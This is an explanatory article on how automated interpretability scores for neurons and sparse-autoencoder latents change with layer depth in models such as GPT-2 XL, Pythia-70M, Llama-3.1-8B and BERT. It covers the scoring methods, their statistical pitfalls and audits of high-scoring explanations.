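# How interpretability scores of neurons and dictionary latents change with network depth

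## What the scores measure and how they are compared across layers

Automated interpretability methods use language models to describe the internal parts of a neural network. One model receives texts that strongly activate a given part of the network and writes a short description of what those texts have in common. Another model uses the description to predict where that part will be active in other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score. Researchers use these scores to compare networks and ways of dividing a network into parts. Because a network processes text in a sequence of layers, they also use the scores to compare early layers with late ones.

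Interpretability scores fall with depth in some studies, rise after the first layers in others, and peak in the middle layers in still others. These results are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers scored, on which texts, and by what rule.

### Layers, neurons and dictionary latents

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind GPT-style language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the next stage as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP computes on the result. Both add their output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the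 residual stream. After the last block, the network converts it into probabilities for the next token. A "layer" in a depth comparison is one of these blocks.

An MLP neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP computes for each token. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Many neurons are active in several unrelated contexts, which makes them hard to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving features overlapping directions in activation space. If so, it is better to explain these directions than individual neurons.

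A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. Researchers record a layer's activations over a large body of text and train the SAE to reproduce them. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, an activation vector x gives

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the rows fᵢ of the matrix M are the learned directions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the coefficients cᵢ to zero. A dictionary latent is one direction fᵢ, and its activation is the coefficient cᵢ. The average number of latents active on a token, L0, measures how sparse the dictionary is. In this design each SAE belongs to a single layer, so a comparison of latents across depth is also a comparison between separately trained dictionaries.

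Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any scalar function of the network's input as a unit, which includes both neurons and latents. They treat an explanation as an approximation of that function in words, so it is an input-side explanation, a description of the text that activates the unit. An output-side explanation describes what the unit makes the model more or less likely to say. An input-side explanation can be correct without showing how the unit affects the output. OpenAI's summary of its neuron study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and "active on full stops" would be a correct input-side explanation in either case.

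### From activating texts to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the explain-and-score procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applying it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The procedure uses three models, usually called the subject, which is the network under study, the explainer, which writes a description of a neuron, and the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from that description (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*, lecture notes).

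Cunningham and colleagues adapted the procedure to dictionary latents. They take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them, with the numbers, to GPT-4, which proposes an explanation. GPT-3.5 then receives the explanation and ten other fragments, five highly activating and five random, and predicts an activation for each token. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. They exclude a latent if fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments show any variation in its activation, so the average scores leave out the rarest latents.

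Each step involves a choice that can change the score of the same neuron or latent. Lee and colleagues changed only the layout of the explainer's prompt. The mean score of randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but hardly changed with GPT-4. The choice of example texts also matters. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. When they drew these only from a latent's strongest activations, the explanations were narrower and did worse on passages where the latent was weakly active.

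### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The simulation score is a Pearson correlation over all the tokens in the scoring passages. With aₜ for the true activation on token t, pₜ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their means,

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

A perfect simulation scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. An invented passage of five tokens shows how the measure behaves.

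| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulation A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Every row has a mean of 2. For simulation A, the numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(48 × 80), about 62, so r is about 0.97. Simulation A overshoots the peak and misses the small activation on token 5, but these errors barely lower r. Simulation B has the same spike one token later. Its numerator is −20 and r is about −0.32, worse than a blind guess would score on average. The size of the spike does not affect r, because multiplying all predictions by a positive constant leaves a correlation unchanged.

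In detection, the scorer uses the explanation to judge which whole passages activate the unit, without having to identify the tokens where it activates. The passage in the table does activate the unit, so a scorer could correctly answer "yes" using the interpretation behind either simulation. Paulo and colleagues call detection more forgiving than simulation for this reason.

Fuzzing again tests which tokens activate the unit, but in a simpler form. The scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the unit. A scorer who expected the activation on token 4 would wrongly reject the passage with token 3 marked. That counts as one wrong answer among many judgments, whereas the same mistake gave simulation B a negative correlation.

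Detection and fuzzing scores are accuracies, usually balanced accuracies, which average the share of positive items the scorer accepts and the share of negative items it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues attached random explanations to latents, the median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing and −0.02 for simulation. Explanations written by Llama 3.1 70B had median scores of 0.74 for detection, 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.29 for simulation. A drop of 0.1 is therefore not equivalent across these scales.

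The scores also rank units differently. Paulo and colleagues compared scores for 800 explanations of latents in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing but only 0.44 between simulation and detection. One latent, whose explanation mentions web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Telling a marked address from other marked text is easy, but predicting which parts of the address the latent is active on is much harder. Another latent, whose explanation describes verbs that link a subject to further information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because the explanation identifies the right kind of word but is too vague about the contexts in which the latent is active. If late layers contain more units that depend on context in this way, detection scores could fall with depth while fuzzing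 scores stay level.

### Which passages enter the score

Most units are inactive on most text. For all but the most common latents, ten random 64-token fragments will probably contain no strong activation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use Bills and colleagues' top-and-random scoring, which mixes a unit's strongest activating texts with randomly drawn ones. They consider random-only scoring the more accurate test when the sample is large enough. On their small samples it gave much lower scores, as they expected, because random fragments miss the rare large activations that mostly determine the correlation.

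Top-and-random scoring penalizes overly broad explanations too little. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but a few random passages will rarely contain "stop" in any other setting, so the explanation can still score well. To measure the effect, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with well-matched concepts, doubled the number of inputs labelled with the concept by adding random ones, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. Ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of units on average, but correlation on top-and-random samples fell for only 60%.

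Passages also differ in their overall level of activation, and a simulator can get a positive score by predicting only that level. Suppose we add a second passage of five tokens, on which the unit does not activate, to the passage in the table. A simulator could predict 5 on every token of the first passage and 0 on every token of the second, without distinguishing between tokens within either passage. Its predictions would still correlate with the true activations at about 0.42 over the ten tokens.

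Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint, gives the general formula:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean, and r_b is the correlation between the passage means. η² is the fraction of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same fraction for the predictions. A predictor that assigns every token its passage's true mean scores exactly η. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons with their original top-and-random passages, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. This predictor is a benchmark that requires the true activations, and Chen does not claim that GPT-4 exploited the arrangement of the passages. Still, η depends on how a unit's activity clusters in text. If late units tended to be active across whole passages and early ones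 on single words, pooled scores could change with depth for that reason alone.

Fuzzing items can also reveal the correct answer without the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, stores passages that usually have the strongest activation at the centre. For 500 latents from one layer of GPT-2 small, Chen tried the rule "say yes if the centre token is marked". The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same items. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880 if the marks on the negative items are placed randomly. A separate test of simulation scores, on 49 latents, did not show that centred passages changed the ranking of latents, so the level of a score is more doubtful than the ranking.

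Absolute scores are also hard to compare between pipelines. In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues score each latent on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses 14 passages in its detection-style test: two with the highest activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random. If a latent doesn't activate on any of the ten random passages, a scorer that always answers "inactive" gets 71% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

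### Depth profiles and three claims about them

A depth profile plots the mean score of the sampled units at each layer against the layer. Paulo and colleagues plot medians of about 300 latents per layer instead, and Cunningham and colleagues plot means of 150. Lee and colleagues sampled only 10 or 20 neurons per layer in their random sets, which is suitable for averaging over the whole network but makes the average for any single layer very noisy.

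"Interpretability declines with depth" can mean that absolute scores fall. Atkinson and Feucht, for example, describe the GPT-2 XL scores as generally low and getting lower in deeper layers. Applying one scoring procedure at every layer is enough to establish this kind of decline.

A reported decline with depth can also mean that the latents' advantage over a baseline shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their latents with directions from simpler methods, such as independent component analysis, and find that the latents score clearly higher in early layers but only slightly higher in the last. This advantage can shrink even when the latents' own scores don't fall. For example, if the latents score 0.5 at two layers while the baseline rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the advantage drops from 0.3 to 0.1.

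A claim that interpretability falls with depth can also mean that the share of explainable units falls, where "explainable" means scoring above some threshold. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL with scores of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total. Lee and colleagues report that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers. This result describes only the very top of the distribution, so it doesn't determine the average score in each layer. For example, if one unit scores 0.9 and nine score 0.1, their mean is 0.18, the same as if all ten scored 0.18. With a threshold of 0.8, however, the explainable share is 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

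### Two families of cause

Any of these quantities may change with depth because the units themselves differ by layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later latents may be more complex because they build on earlier ones, and that they are often best explained by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues designed a separate measure, intervention scoring, for such effects. EleutherAI found that a substantial portion of the latents in GPT-2's early layers respond to particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text. A short description suits such latents well.

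The trend may also arise because the measurement does not work the same way at every layer. Cunningham and colleagues note that explainer models sometimes miss patterns that centre on the previous or next token. Passages of 32 tokens are too short to show patterns that depend on more text. Dictionaries for different layers of one model can also differ in sparsity. In the largest Gemma 2 9B dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used, L0 ranges from 30 to 66. Finally, a high score need not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers score about as well as SAEs trained on trained ones.

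The two families of causes can act together. If late units depend more on context and simulators handle context poorly, scores fall with depth because of a real difference between layers, but the steepness of the fall depends on the simulator, and a better one would flatten it. To separate the causes, researchers need experiments that hold one side fixed, either by scoring the same units with a different method or by applying the same method to units matched across layers for properties such as how often they are active.

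## Neurons in GPT-2 XL: scores that fall with depth

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large depth profile in May 2023, covering all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They used GPT-4 both to explain each neuron and to simulate its activations from that explanation. The scores were low on average and fell from the early layers to the late ones. OpenAI released all the explanations and scores, and other researchers have since re-examined them.

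### Scores by layer

According to Lee and colleagues, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and showed GPT-4 the five excerpts on which each neuron's activation peaked highest. Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 texts and the top 20. The discrepancy matters little when comparing scores across layers, as long as the procedure was the same at all 48.

The low, declining scores that Atkinson and Feucht describe come from random texts alone, and top-and-random scoring gave higher values. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the released activations, reports an average score of 0.15 and also a decline with depth. This average is probably a top-and-random score, since Chen's sample of 400 neurons averaged 0.160 on the original top-and-random passages. If so, scores decline with depth under both random-only and top-and-random scoring.

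Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10, almost the same as the whole network's average of about 0.15. If scores never rise with depth, either the earliest layers score far above the rest or the decline is slight. For example, if the 37 layers after layer 10 averaged 0.10, the ten layers before it would have to average about 0.34 to produce the network's average. If the later layers averaged 0.14, the first ten would need to average only about 0.19. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mostly in early layers, which favours a steep early drop, though their finding only concerns the top of the distribution.

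Scores also drop sharply as the subject model gets larger, which OpenAI suggested is "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Larger models usually have more layers, but this would lower the average score only if difficulty grows with the number of preceding layers. If difficulty instead depended on relative depth, so that a layer halfway through a small model was as hard to explain as one halfway through a large model, adding layers would leave the average unchanged.

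The data contain a known error. In an August 2023 notice, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models with an optimized version of GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation, instead of the original one. For GPT-2 small, the median error in an activation was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of this size seem unlikely to produce a trend across 48 layers, although the notice doesn't break them down by layer.

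### Predicting activations from the current token

Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with a much simpler predictor, a token lookup table. For each neuron, the table stores the average activation on every token in the vocabulary. To predict the activation at position t, it looks up the token vₜ at that position and ignores the rest of the text:

pₜ = m(vₜ)

where m(v) is the neuron's average activation on token v. If the averages come from the same text that the predictions are scored on, the correlation with the true activations is

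r = √[Var(m(vₜ)) / Var(aₜ)]

The score r is the square root of the share of the neuron's variance that the current token accounts for. A neuron that activates equally on every "stop" and on nothing else gets 1. Suppose another neuron activates on "stop" only after "don't", which precedes a quarter of all occurrences of "stop". The table then predicts a quarter of the full activation on every "stop", and r is about 0.5. A neuron that activates throughout passages about cooking, regardless of the individual words, gets a score close to 0.

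The lookup table's scores also fall with depth in the comparison that Atkinson and Feucht describe. No language model takes part in the table's predictions, so a weak explainer or simulator can't be responsible for this decline. This suggests that early neurons depend largely on one token and later neurons depend more on context. The architecture makes this likely, since only one attention layer has added anything to the token's own vector before it reaches the first MLP.

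The table performs badly on new text for tokens that were rare in the text used to build it. If late neurons respond to rarer tokens than early ones do, the table's score would fall with depth even if every neuron depended on a single token.

The same comparison includes a third method, in which GPT-4 explains a neuron from the tokens with the highest averages in the table. These explanations can't describe context, because the table discards it. The table is useful for finding neurons that depend on context, because these can have a good explanation but a poor lookup score. According to the paper's credits, Dan Mossing found "simile neurons" this way.

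Early neurons can also depend on context, not just on the current token. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built a predictor that extends a token lookup table with context. They take the texts that most activate a neuron, cut away the preceding words until cutting more would drop the activation below half its original value, and test which of the remaining words matter. This gives a graph of activating tokens and the earlier tokens they require. In a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer, these graphs predicted activations better than a lookup table did. For example, one neuron in layer 1 activates on "except" when words such as "everyone" come before it, whereas a lookup table would predict some activation on every "except".

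Scores also decline with depth under a quite different scoring method. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues that explains a unit from the short word sequences that activate it most. A language model writes new text to fit the explanation, and the score is how many standard deviations more the unit activates on this text than on unrelated text. For directions found by an earlier dictionary-learning method in BERT, an older language model, scores were worse in later layers. Correlation-based scoring alone is therefore less likely to be the cause of the decline. But because SASC builds its explanations from short sequences, it has the same difficulty with units that depend on longer context.

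### Directions in layer 10

Low scores could mean that a layer computes things that are hard to describe, or that individual neurons are the wrong parts to describe. Bills and colleagues tested the second possibility by searching for better directions, each a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. With hₜ for the vector of neuron activations on token t, a direction d has the activation

aₜ(d) = d · hₜ

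The procedure starts from a random direction d, and GPT-4 explains it and simulates its activations. With the simulated activations held fixed, gradient ascent adjusts d to raise their correlation with aₜ(d). GPT-4 then explains the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons scored with the original method. The average neuron score is therefore a poor measure of how much explainable structure a layer has, since a layer with a low average can still contain directions whose activations a short explanation predicts well.

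It's less clear how much the neurons themselves account for the drop in scores. The comparison is between directions that the procedure optimized for a high score and neurons that nobody selected. A direction in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 adjustable weights, and the search can settle on whatever concept is easiest to describe. A direction can score well even if the network doesn't use it in later computation. The directions the search finds could also miss much of a layer's activity.

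The result also comes only from layer 10, so it is compatible with two explanations for the low scores of late neurons. If the search did equally well in layer 40, the problem would seem to be the use of neurons as units. If it did much worse there, the late layers themselves would seem harder to describe.

More recent work makes neurons look better as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and that a circuit of roughly 100 neurons is enough for a subject-verb agreement benchmark. This result concerns how many neurons a task needs and doesn't show that each one has a short description, so it can be true alongside low explanation scores.

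### An audit of the highest-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations that score at least 0.8 are nearly complete, as the score suggests. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons they counted with such scores, and read each explanation as a claim that the neuron has a positive activation on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

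To test whether each neuron activates where it should, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covers them. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

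The mean precision was 0.64, so about 36% of the items that an explanation described did not activate the neuron. The mean recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the items that did activate it. The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron's explanation was "years, specifically four-digit years", but the neuron activated on 1959 and not on 2003. Another explanation mentioned the word "most", but that neuron activated in "most people" and not in "the most talented artist".

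The recall figure somewhat understates the quality of the explanations. Any activation above zero counts as a miss if the explanation doesn't cover it, even though GPT-4 saw only the strongest activations when writing the explanations. The low precision is harder to attribute to the threshold, because a threshold of zero makes it easy for a neuron to count as active.

Such explanations can still get high scores because top-and-random scoring is lenient towards overly broad descriptions, and Huang and colleagues calculate how lenient. Bills and colleagues used ten texts per explanation, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error comes to light only if a random text contains "2001". If a fraction q of texts does, the probability that at least one of the five contains it is

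1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

For q = 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so the faulty explanation would almost always receive a perfect score. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. But all of these neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the score is uninformative over its full range.

The published error rates are averages over the whole sample, not rates for each layer. But high-scoring explanations cluster by depth, and given Lee and colleagues' finding about the top 1,000, the audited sample probably comes mostly from early layers too. The errors are therefore large in the layers where the explanations look best. Whether they are even larger in late layers matters for the depth profile. If overly broad explanations inflate early scores more than late ones, the true decline is less steep than the published one.

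People can also find these explanations convincing. In a study by Lee and colleagues, five of the authors rated explanations for neurons with scores above 0.35 while looking at the neurons' activations. Each rated one neuron per layer. Explanations that GPT-4 wrote with the original prompt averaged 4.37 out of 5. The raters judged how well an explanation fitted the texts they were shown, whereas Huang and colleagues searched for texts on which it would fail.

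Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their explanations suggest. They ran the model on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should then answer 2001. They ran similar tests on groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they had more. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens had much larger effects.

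These effects were strongest in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons that best tracked the tokens accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. In the middle and late layers, the researchers saw an effect only when they changed several consecutive layers together. This agrees with the lookup table's results, since the first-layer neurons that track tokens also carry information about those tokens to the rest of the network. However, the first layer has an advantage in this test because a change there reaches every later layer.

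### Trained explainers and a profile that turns upward

OpenAI found that average scores rise with the capability of the explainer, and that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by humans. Better explainers might therefore raise the scores of late neurons more than those of early ones. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, is the largest later test. It describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reports scores by layer.

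The simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict activations from descriptions. The explainer is a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on its own best descriptions. GPT-4o-mini first wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 random neurons, and the one with the highest simulation score for each neuron became training data. The trained explainer then wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and the best-scoring one entered the database. Since a Llama neuron can have large negative as well as large positive activations, the two directions were described separately.

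The mean score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. The pattern is similar when the untrained GPT-4o-mini or a trained Llama model writes the descriptions, so the rise doesn't depend on one explainer. The scores are also much higher than in GPT-2 XL. The most common scores in a layer are close to or above 0.5, while in most layers of the earlier study they are near 0.

Part of this difference in level comes from the simulator. For 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator, and a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.55. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model that they had only prompted, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The trained simulator may be better at its task, but Choi and colleagues warn that it could also have learned links between descriptions and activations that a human reader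 wouldn't recognise. Its training neurons came from all layers, so it could have learned such links for late neurons as well, and changing the explainer wouldn't reveal this.

The scoring texts differ too. Choi and colleagues used 20 top-activating texts and five random ones, while Bills and colleagues used five of each. Choi and colleagues' mix gives more weight to strong activations and less to cases where a broad description wrongly predicts activity. It also combines chat conversations with web text.

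In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores form two clusters. The mean in these layers can rise because more neurons fall in the upper cluster, even if neurons in the lower cluster are no easier to explain.

The Llama profile shows that automated scores for MLP neurons don't always fall steadily with depth. But it can't establish that weak explanations caused the decline in GPT-2 XL, because the subject model, the simulator and the texts all differed. Scoring GPT-2 XL's neurons on the original texts with a trained simulator would separate the simulator's effect from those of the model and the texts.

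## Dictionaries in small language models: an advantage that shrinks with depth

Bills and colleagues searched only one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, and compared the latents' scores with those of directions from four simpler methods.

### Latents and baselines in Pythia-70M

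Pythia-70M has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Each dictionary in the main comparison has 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues used the same sparsity coefficient, α = 0.00086, for every layer. They applied top-and-random scoring to 150 latents per layer and to 150 directions from each baseline.

The simplest of the four baselines is the default basis, which treats each of the 512 numbers in the residual vector as a unit. Another uses random directions. For both, the researchers replaced negative activations with zero, since a latent's activation can't be negative. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve. A feature that is absent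 from most tokens and strong on a few has this kind of distribution, and Cunningham and colleagues give this as the reason ICA was the best baseline.

The latents clearly outscored the baselines in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4 they scored about as well as ICA, and in layer 5 they barely improved on the baselines.

Scores vary widely within a layer. The first five latents of layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, a standard deviation of about 0.28. If that spread is typical, the difference between two means of 150 units has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. A large lead in an early layer is well outside that margin, but a lead of 0.03 in the last layer could be due to chance.

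The latents differ from the baselines in bias as well as direction. A latent has a negative bias, so it is active only when the residual vector extends far enough along its direction, whereas a PCA direction is active for half of all possible vectors. To test whether this makes latents easier to describe, Cunningham and colleagues let only K of the PCA or ICA directions be active on each token, where K was a dictionary's average number of active latents in that layer. The difference in bias accounted for only a small fraction of the latents' lead.

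ICA was trained on about 4 million activation vectors, fewer than the other methods. A commenter on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, suggested that ICA might beat the published baseline with more data, but would still miss rare features because it can't learn more directions than the activations have dimensions. With a stronger ICA baseline, the latents' lead might end before layer 4.

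### Scores within and between fragments

In the residual stream, top-and-random scoring can hide the latents' advantage. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an earlier blog post from the same project, describes a test in layer 2 of Pythia-70M in which latents scored no higher than the default basis with this scoring. But when the top and random fragments were scored separately, the latents beat every baseline on both.

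Some coordinates of the residual stream stay high throughout a fragment, for example one made up mostly of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is enough to tell these fragments from random ones, which raises the between-passage part of the correlation in Chen's formula. If the baselines' activity extended across more of each fragment in later layers, their scores would rise and the latents' lead would shrink, even if the latents were as easy to describe as before.

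Cunningham and colleagues found that latents still scored higher than the baseline directions under random-only scoring, again with the largest leads in early layers, so the selection of top fragments can't fully explain the pattern. Random-only scores probably understate the latents' lead, since latents are active on fewer tokens than the baseline directions and a random fragment contains less of their activity.

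The MLP results are harder to compare across depth because many latents never activated, though many others scored higher than neurons. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. A large fraction were active in early layers, however, so an average score there describes much more of the dictionary than it does in late layers. The main comparison doesn't have this problem because it uses residual-stream dictionaries, which could have at least four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions before some stopped activating.

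### Three possible causes

Cunningham and colleagues describe a decline in the latents' lead over the baselines, and that lead depends on both sets of scores. The three causes they suggest are mainly reasons for the latents' scores to fall.

They suggest that sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, so that their latents match the network's own features less closely. ICA doesn't depend on the autoencoder's training, so its score could stay level while the latents' score fell.

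Alternatively, later features may be more complex because they build on earlier ones. Even a perfect dictionary would then contain latents that are hard to describe briefly, and their scores would fall towards the score of an arbitrary direction. ICA's score would probably fall too, to the extent that ICA finds the same features.

The remaining suggestion is that later features are often best explained by their effect on the output. GPT-4 wrote the explanations from only texts and activations, so it had no information about these effects.

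A simulation score can't distinguish complexity from output effects, because in both cases GPT-4's explanation predicts activations badly. Comparing how scores change with depth for the latents and for ICA would help distinguish poor dictionaries from features that are hard to describe, but not conclusively, because ICA might also get worse at finding features in later layers. The random-only and top-K tests address other objections and don't rule out complexity, output effects or poor dictionaries.

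Testing whether the autoencoders are at fault would require comparing layers whose dictionaries are equally good. Cunningham and colleagues report one measure of quality for layer 2. Replacing that layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. Even an early dictionary can therefore lose a lot of information.

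### A latent that predicts a closing parenthesis

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate output effects with a latent from layer 5, the last layer. When they converted its direction straight into next-token scores, the top tokens were all variants of the closing parenthesis.

To find out what activates this latent, they sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was at least half its maximum. They then removed each layer 4 latent in turn and measured how much the activation dropped. Repeating this for the most influential latents gave a tree of causes that reaches back through earlier layers. They interpret the earlier layers as detecting the situations that precede a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and phrases.

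The short explanation "predicts a closing parenthesis" describes the latent's effect on the output. An equally short explanation of its input, "tokens inside parentheses", would lead a simulator to predict activation on every word of a long parenthesis. The latent is presumably most active where the parenthesis is about to end, which is harder to recognise from a description.

The example also shows why complexity and output effects are hard to separate. The latent's input is complex because it combines several kinds of earlier latent, and these share a likely next token.

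One hand-picked latent can't show how common such units are in layer 5. A latent can also have both a clear output effect and an input that is easy to describe. For example, another latent in the paper is active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s".

### One dictionary for every layer of BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a single dictionary on the activations of all layers of BERT. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, they expected the same directions, which they called transformer factors, to recur at different depths. A factor has a separate activation at each layer, and the texts that activate it can change from one layer to the next.

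*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) applied SASC to 1,500 of these factors at 13 depths (the input embeddings and BERT's 12 layers). The researchers ran three-word sequences through BERT, found the 50 that most activated each factor, and gave GPT-3 a random 30 of them. GPT-3 proposed five explanations, then wrote ten texts to fit each one and ten unrelated texts. An explanation's score is the factor's mean activation on the fitting texts minus its mean activation on the unrelated texts, in standard deviations. Each factor was assigned its highest-scoring explanation. Scores averaged 1.77 over all layers and tended to fall with depth.

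Descriptions written by people also score badly in late layers. Singh and colleagues scored Yun and colleagues' descriptions of 18 factors at layer 10, and 14 scored below 0.5. For eight of the 18, Yun and colleagues had also checked how many of the 200 strongest activations at that layer matched the description.

| Description of the factor at layer 10 | Strongest activations that match | SASC score |
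| --- | --- | --- |
| Something unfortunate happened | 100% | 2.43 |
| Consecutive years naming a sports season | 95.5% | 1.35 |
| Doing or making something again | 100% | 0.84 |
| African names | 100% | 0.35 |
| Unit conversion in parentheses | 95.5% | −0.11 |
| Describing someone by paraphrase | 98.5% | −0.13 |
| Institution with its abbreviation | 63% | −0.42 |
| Lists of nouns | 100% | −0.83 |

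The two measures test different things, so a description that is too broad can match every strong activation and still lead GPT-3 to write texts that don't activate the factor. But several descriptions with negative scores concern a text's form more than its subject, which suggests a weakness in the method. SASC prompts GPT-3 to write phrases similar to a concept, and phrases about unit conversion needn't contain anything like "56 inches (140 cm)". SASC also averages BERT's vectors over the whole text before computing a factor's activation, which dilutes a pattern that appears at a single token. For the list factor, GPT-3's own explanation was about aspects of culture "such as art, music, literature, history, and technology". That explanation scored 9.83, possibly because texts written to fit it contain lists.

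The wording of an explanation can even make a single factor's score fall with depth. One factor responds to the word "left", in several senses at layer 0 and only as a form of "leave" by layer 4. GPT-3's explanations of it scored 5.87 at layer 0 and 0.91 at layer 2, while the human descriptions scored 3.68 and 5.30. GPT-3's explanation at layer 2 was "leaving or being left", which also fits texts that don't contain the word "left". The human description named the word and said that it was a verb.

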